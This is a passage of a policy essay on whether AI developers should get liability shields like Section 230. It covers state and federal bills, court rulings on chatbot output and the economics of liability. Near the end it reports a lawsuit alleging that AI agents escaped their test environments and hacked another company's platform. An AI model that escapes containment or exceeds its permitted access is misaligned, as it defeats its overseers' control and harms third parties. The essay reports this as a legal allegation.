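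Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That exaggerates, because the bill would not shield companies from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. But the legal scholars Munis interviewed were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. PPC Land notes that American nuclear law, by comparison, makes companies responsible regardless of intent and backs this with industry-funded insurance pools, which paid out roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

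Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors every year, and would forbid them to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also covers the risks chatbots pose to children. Munis reports that developers would be liable if a model harmed a child, but the bill's text does not give the child's family a right to damages. Instead, the state attorney general alone could sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers. SB 3261 would therefore have left damages law unchanged.

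Neither bill became law. Cunningham told Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill never left committee and returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) shows that SB 3261 was still in committee in mid-May.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, in July. Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The law requires the largest developers to report incidents, undergo annual audits and publish how they assess catastrophic risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only the attorney general can enforce it, as with the similar laws in California and New York. OpenAI's support for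 the law suggests that the company wanted the shield but could do without it.

The closest federal counterpart is much narrower. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system's wrong diagnosis, for example, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. Someone who asked a chatbot for medical advice at home could still sue the developer.

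To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the product before deployment, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, including any hidden text given to the model before a user's question. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failures, and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem. A developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only for harm caused by the delay. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

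In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis says, fairly, that her bill does not provide "blanket immunity". Her office argues that differences in liability rules between states discourage investment in AI for professionals. This applies Chander's argument about investors to a new industry, but her office gives no evidence that any investment was lost.

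The RISE Act avoids the problem that Carafano faced under Section 230, because a patient knows whom to sue and doctors usually carry insurance. But the doctor may be unable to detect a flaw in the model that the developer could have fixed, and the bill would weaken the developer's financial reason to fix it. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced.

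### Overriding state law

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, makes the historical argument most often. In May 2025 he opened a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by asking Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet" (transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman*, 2025). He said Washington had chosen a style of regulation that was "intentionally and decisively light touch". In his account, Congress deregulated through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included Section 230, and in 1998 suspended internet taxes so that differing state laws would not stifle online commerce. He contrasted this with the "command and control policies of Europe" and said the United States now faced the same choice over AI.

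This is close to Chander's broad version of the thesis, but the laws Cruz groups together did different things. The tax moratorium stopped states from collecting money but did not affect injured people's right to sue, while Section 230 blocked lawsuits. A member of Congress could accept all of Cruz's account of the 1990s and still have to decide which of these precedents AI should follow. *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists liability shields such as Section 230 among the policies he wants to re-create. Yet according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025), the bill he released in September 2025 would let companies request two-year waivers from certain federal regulations, which differ from immunity in a damages suit.

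The National Law Review recounts two failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove the first from a large budget bill, and the second was part of the annual defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and for a national standard that Congress could enact.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Two of its proposals matter for liability. The first is that states should not regulate AI development, which the administration considers an interstate matter that affects foreign policy and national security. The second, as Tran reports, is that states should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their ...".

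The second proposal would work as a liability shield that, like Section 230, leaves only the user responsible. If a criminal used an AI model to imitate a man's voice and trick his mother out of her savings, she could not use state law to make the developer pay, even if it had carelessly left out an obvious safeguard. The developer in the chemical weapon example would also be protected. Unlike SB 3444, the proposal would cover small harms as well as catastrophes, and it does not require developers to publish anything to qualify for protection.

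The framework would still allow other claims. Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026), a law firm's summary, says states could keep enforcing general child protection and consumer protection laws. Claims over a model's own behavior should also remain possible, because they don't involve a third party's crime. One example is the suit against Character Technologies over a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbot.

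The framework does not settle the cases in between. Tran expects that a specific duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis, would probably survive. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring how people use their models, a developer could argue that the state was really punishing it for what users did. State legislators might then avoid broad duties.

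Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4, 2026 with a different kind of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about their use or deployment. It would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, for example. New federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

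Under that wording, most damages claims would probably survive. Negligence and product liability law apply to cars and ladders as well as to AI, so they do not "specifically" regulate AI development. The three state safety laws give victims no right to sue, so replacing them would not take one away. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. His objection is about who may write the rules for AI, not whether injured people can collect damages.

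### Bills that draw the opposite lesson

Two days before the White House published its framework, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark 30 years of Section 230. Senators of both parties criticized the statute, but most did not support full repeal, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). Cruz, the leading advocate of the 1990s model, also criticized its best-known liability rule, accusing Big Tech of misusing Section 230 to silence Americans. Carson testified that Congress should avoid repeating its mistakes with AI.

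On the same day, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that goes much further. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, it would end Section 230 two years after enactment and require chatbot developers to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would also treat AI systems as products and let users or the government sue over death, illness, mental anguish, property damage or financial loss. Blackburn presents it as the single federal rulebook that Trump had asked for, and as an alternative to "AI amnesty". Her draft is good evidence that a national standard does not have to protect developers from lawsuits, since it would expose them to more.

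*AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses the innovation thesis to defend Section 230. ITIF credits the law with having "positively shaped the U.S. digital economy" and predicts that ending it would bring many frivolous suits. Platforms would mostly win these under the First Amendment, but the legal costs could ruin smaller services. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Section 230 for platforms. It gives much less support to ITIF's objection to a proposed duty of care for chatbots, because ITIF says it is unclear how Section 230 applies to AI-generated content. Congress could impose the duty and leave Section 230 in place.

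By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a duty of care himself. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on his talks with the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Such a power to block products before release would be far from the light-touch approach of the 1990s. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that broke the duty, or which state damages claims would survive.

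In October, a House Democrat released a draft meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a liability shield for AI developers, a general preemption of state AI laws, or a federal right to sue developers, so ordinary state law still governs most claims over AI harm. The current Congress ends in early January, when the RISE Act and every other unpassed bill will lapse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), published in the online legal publication Lawfare, notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. A standalone shield is therefore unlikely, but preemption could still pass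 as part of a deal, since Trahan and Klobuchar have both been willing to negotiate over it. Klobuchar's stated condition is that developers must work with government experts to test their models.

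## Are AI developers in the same position as internet platforms?

Since Congress has not acted, courts have to decide whether Section 230 covers text generated by AI models. The answer depends on authorship, because a service has no protection for material it helped create. When a chatbot writes a false paragraph about someone, the company that built the chatbot looks a lot like a co-author. Whether developers should have immunity is a separate question, and the reasons for protecting platforms only partly apply to them.

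### Who is the author of a chatbot's answer?

Courts usually ask whether a service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a roommate-finding site. Section 230 protected the site's open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some users wrote discriminatory descriptions. It did not protect the site's own search and email systems, which filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

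A chatbot resembles both parts of that site because the user types into an open box, but the company's system writes the reply. Perault (2023), in *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT*, finds it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model plays no part in developing the text when it drafts an essay or summarizes search results. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. Perault thinks a company might keep its protection if it used a model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

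Perault, who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites Kosseff on Section 230's role in the rise of the internet. He wants Congress to give AI some protection, but he doesn't think the existing statute provides it. Kosseff's 2019 book predates ChatGPT and is about companies that host their users' content, so people who cite it on behalf of AI developers are extending his argument to a different kind of company.

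Wyden and Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with Perault. In *The authors of Section 230* (2023), they write that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that generative AI applications "by definition, create content". Cox applied this to a real case in an interview with McCarty Carino (2023), *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots*. ChatGPT had made up an accusation that a law professor sexually harassed a student, along with a Washington Post article it cited as evidence. Cox said Section 230 clearly would not protect that output. His opinion doesn't bind a court, but it fits the statute's text.

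Jess Miers made the best-known case for protecting AI developers in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), when she worked for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. She argued that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user asks for something, and that it builds its answers from other people's text. Courts had already protected Google when its software handled other people's text in similar ways. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase, a man searched for his own name and found a result that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a child indecency case. He lost because the words came from someone else's page, although Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font. Federal trial courts have also protected autocomplete, which predicts words as a language model does. They reasoned that the suggested terms show only that other users and websites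 have connected a name with them.

AI developers are comparable to internet platforms when a model reproduces what someone else has written, but not when it generates a made-up accusation, because then there is no original page or author. Miers conceded in the comments under her article that remixing was not her strongest argument. She relied more on the idea, which she has since given up, that the user who writes the prompt is the real creator. That is plausible when the user tells a chatbot to write a libel, but not when the user innocently asks who a professor is.

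### What courts have decided

American courts have said little about whether AI developers are in the same position as internet platforms, partly because AI companies have mostly relied on other defenses. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, the company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports. She treated the chatbot as a product, so Garcia's product liability claims could go ahead. She was also not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protected its output as speech, the National Law Review notes.

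Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. Garcia v. Character Technologies does not support this claim because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the judge did not address Section 230. Character.AI later settled the case.

Courts have also applied ordinary law in the defamation cases. When OpenAI defeated the radio host's suit in Georgia, the court relied on ChatGPT's warnings and the company's extensive efforts to reduce false output, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But in July 2026 a judge in Delaware let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false sexual assault accusations that he says its Bard chatbot spread about him. She said the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents,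 Claims Journal (2026) reports.

Bouck v. Meta comes closer to the authorship question. In March 2026 a federal trial court in California allowed claims against Meta to proceed on the theory that its generative advertising tools could make it a creator of unlawful ads. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that the court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, and that its decision does not bind other courts. The same court had held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still describes the protection of generative output as a question of first impression, meaning no precedent settles it.

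On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the court declined to treat the summaries as search results because they were in Google's own words, they included claims that appeared in no source, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. The court also rejected Google's defense that users could check the facts themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

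The injunction is temporary, and the protection for hosts that the court denied Google is weaker than Section 230, because a host can lose it by ignoring a complaint. But the case is a good test of Miers's comparison with search, because Google runs both the search engine and the AI summaries. The summary had added the defamatory part. The law professor Natali Helberger notes in PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) that an ordinary search for the publisher's name did not produce similar results.

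### Do the reasons for immunity carry over?

Platforms have two good arguments for immunity. They cannot check every post before it appears, and a victim can still sue the person who wrote it. AI developers can make the first argument up to a point, since Google can't predict everything its Gemini model will say. But a developer chooses the training data and the safeguards, so it can make harmful answers rarer in all conversations without reading any of them. The second argument often fails completely. Carafano could at least look for an impostor, but a person libeled by an AI often has no one but the developer to sue. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Reason quotes, wrote that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

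Bailey (2023) replies in *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* that responsibility belongs to whoever acts on the output. If a chatbot designs a building that falls down, he would blame the people who approved and built it. His argument is reasonable when a professional is supposed to check the work, but it doesn't help someone the chatbot has libeled or a child who confides in it.

A hypothetical example shows how liability changes a developer's choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would reduce a model's expected harm from $10 million to $3 million, and that a liable developer would pay for all the harm.

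| Choice | Developer's cost without liability | Developer's cost with liability | Cost to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the safeguard | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Install the safeguard | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million |

The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $7 million in harm, so installing it saves society $5 million. A developer with immunity still saves money by skipping it, unless bad publicity would cost more than $2 million. A liable developer installs it even if many victims never sue, as long as it expects to pay for more than about 29 percent of the harm. Above that share, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability by more than $2 million.

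Liability can also do damage. In a second invented example, a chatbot answers medical questions. The answers are worth $20 million to users beyond what they pay, and earn the developer $1 million in profit. Even with every reasonable safeguard, they cause $3 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all of that harm, it would lose $2 million, so it would withdraw the feature, and society would lose a net benefit of $18 million. Perault expects companies to react this way and warns that "valuable features will never be built". GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* reports that criticism alone has already led some companies to block political or controversial output entirely.

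The effect of liability depends heavily on the legal standard. Under negligence law, a developer that had taken reasonable care would not owe the $3 million, so it would keep the feature unless defending lawsuits cost more than its $1 million profit. It would still install the $2 million safeguard in the first example, because a court would probably find it careless not to. Negligence therefore avoids much of the damage in the second example if courts judge care accurately and cheaply, which they often don't.

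Defamation has elements of both examples. Better training can reduce false accusations, but the easiest precaution is to refuse to discuss named people, which would deprive users of much accurate information. A duty to correct errors after a complaint might be a good compromise. It would have helped the Munich publishers, who sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and, according to The Decoder, received no adequate response.

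Self-harm is closer to the safeguard example. The victim is the user, the company's own system produces the words, and a hosted service can look for warning signs over many sessions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose father blames his death on conversations with ChatGPT. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is hard, and a company that fears lawsuits might end conversations that comfort lonely people. But users lose little if a chatbot stops encouraging a child's despair.

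Developers look most like platforms when someone else uses their model to commit a crime. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In such cases, the plaintiff can also sue the user who committed the crime, though he probably can't pay. Much depends on whether a safeguard can distinguish that user from the many people who ask similar questions for harmless reasons. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

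With catastrophes, the bigger danger is that liability deters too little. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so even full liability would give it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. A shield like the one in SB 3444 would weaken that reason further. There may also be no human wrongdoer. In November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction, but not damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform without human intervention. For harms that no company could pay for, rules set in advance make more sense than lawsuits afterward.

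### Would an early shield be hard to undo?

At the Senate hearing in March 2026, Brad Carson made the most developed argument that Section 230's history counts against a liability shield. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he calls the statute's protection for good-faith moderation "very reasonable" but objects to the broad immunity for what users post, which Congress granted when only 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. He says this immunity caused two kinds of stagnation. Courts never developed rules about when platforms should be liable for harm, because they dismissed the cases that would have produced them. He adds that once the industry had grown up around the immunity, changing the law required a political consensus that was "nearly impossible to assemble".

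The AI cases support his point about courts. The Georgia court had to consider how much weight to give warnings and efforts to prevent errors, and the Florida court whether a chatbot is a product. If Section 230 had clearly covered AI output, both cases would probably have ended before the courts reached those questions. His point about Congress is somewhat overstated, since FOSTA cut back the immunity, though only after 22 years and only for sex trafficking.

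Carson also describes the preemption proposals in Congress as a federal immunity for AI. That description fits the White House's proposal on third-party misuse, published two days after he testified, but it is too broad for the later Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would not preempt most damages claims.

Defenders of a shield reply that case-by-case lawmaking is expensive, and disproportionately so for small companies. Perault points out that Google and Microsoft can afford years of litigation over what a duty of care requires, but a start-up may never enter the market. Miers worried in 2023 about independent developers, who could be sued over anything a malicious user got their product to write. Character.AI, a smaller company, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems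 as well as the lawsuits over the deaths of minors, so it is difficult to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, can't monitor conversations or fix copies that other people are running, and they may earn nothing from those copies. It would be unfair to make them pay whenever a stranger removes a safeguard. But a developer that can't recall a model has more reason to test it carefully before release, and immunity would weaken that reason.

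Perault proposes a narrow immunity that would expire after two years. Companies could still be liable in some cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes, and government-funded committees would study the models' effects and recommend permanent rules. This partly answers Carson's worry about repeal, because the immunity would end unless Congress voted to keep it. But Congress can keep extending temporary protections, as it did with the internet tax moratorium of 1998, which began as a three-year measure and which Congress made permanent in 2016. The immunity would also do little about the stagnation in the courts, which would decide few cases while it was in force.

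A conditional shield does better in that respect, because judges would still have to decide whether a developer had met the conditions. Carson himself suggests safe harbors for companies that pass an independent review, and compulsory insurance priced according to a system's risks. The conditions determine whether such a shield preserves the incentive to be careful. In the first invented example, a shield that required the $2 million safeguard would work as well as liability, but one that required only a published safety plan would let the developer skip the safeguard and keep its immunity.

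### Does American AI need immunity?

American companies came to lead the world in AI without settled immunity, which is strong evidence against the claim that the industry needs it to thrive. Within months of ChatGPT's release, both of the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 had said publicly that the law did not cover it, but investors kept funding AI companies. On Techdirt's *intermediary liability* page, Mike Masnick blames Europe's weakness in technology on its rules and courts, and quotes The Economist's remark that Europe has few firms at the forefront of AI. He may be right about European regulation, but immunity can't explain why American AI companies lead Europe's, because they have no settled immunity either.

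The best reply is that courts have issued few damages judgments so far, so the industry has grown up under the threat of liability more than under its actual cost. More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026, according to Stan. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed new ones in October. The families' cases in San Francisco were still undecided on December 1.

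That weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless. Chander's argument is about investors' fears, and an investor who expects large verdicts should hold back before they arrive. AI investors evidently thought the likely profits were worth the risk. But the leading AI companies are mostly very large or very well funded, so their success is weak evidence that a small developer could survive the same lawsuits.
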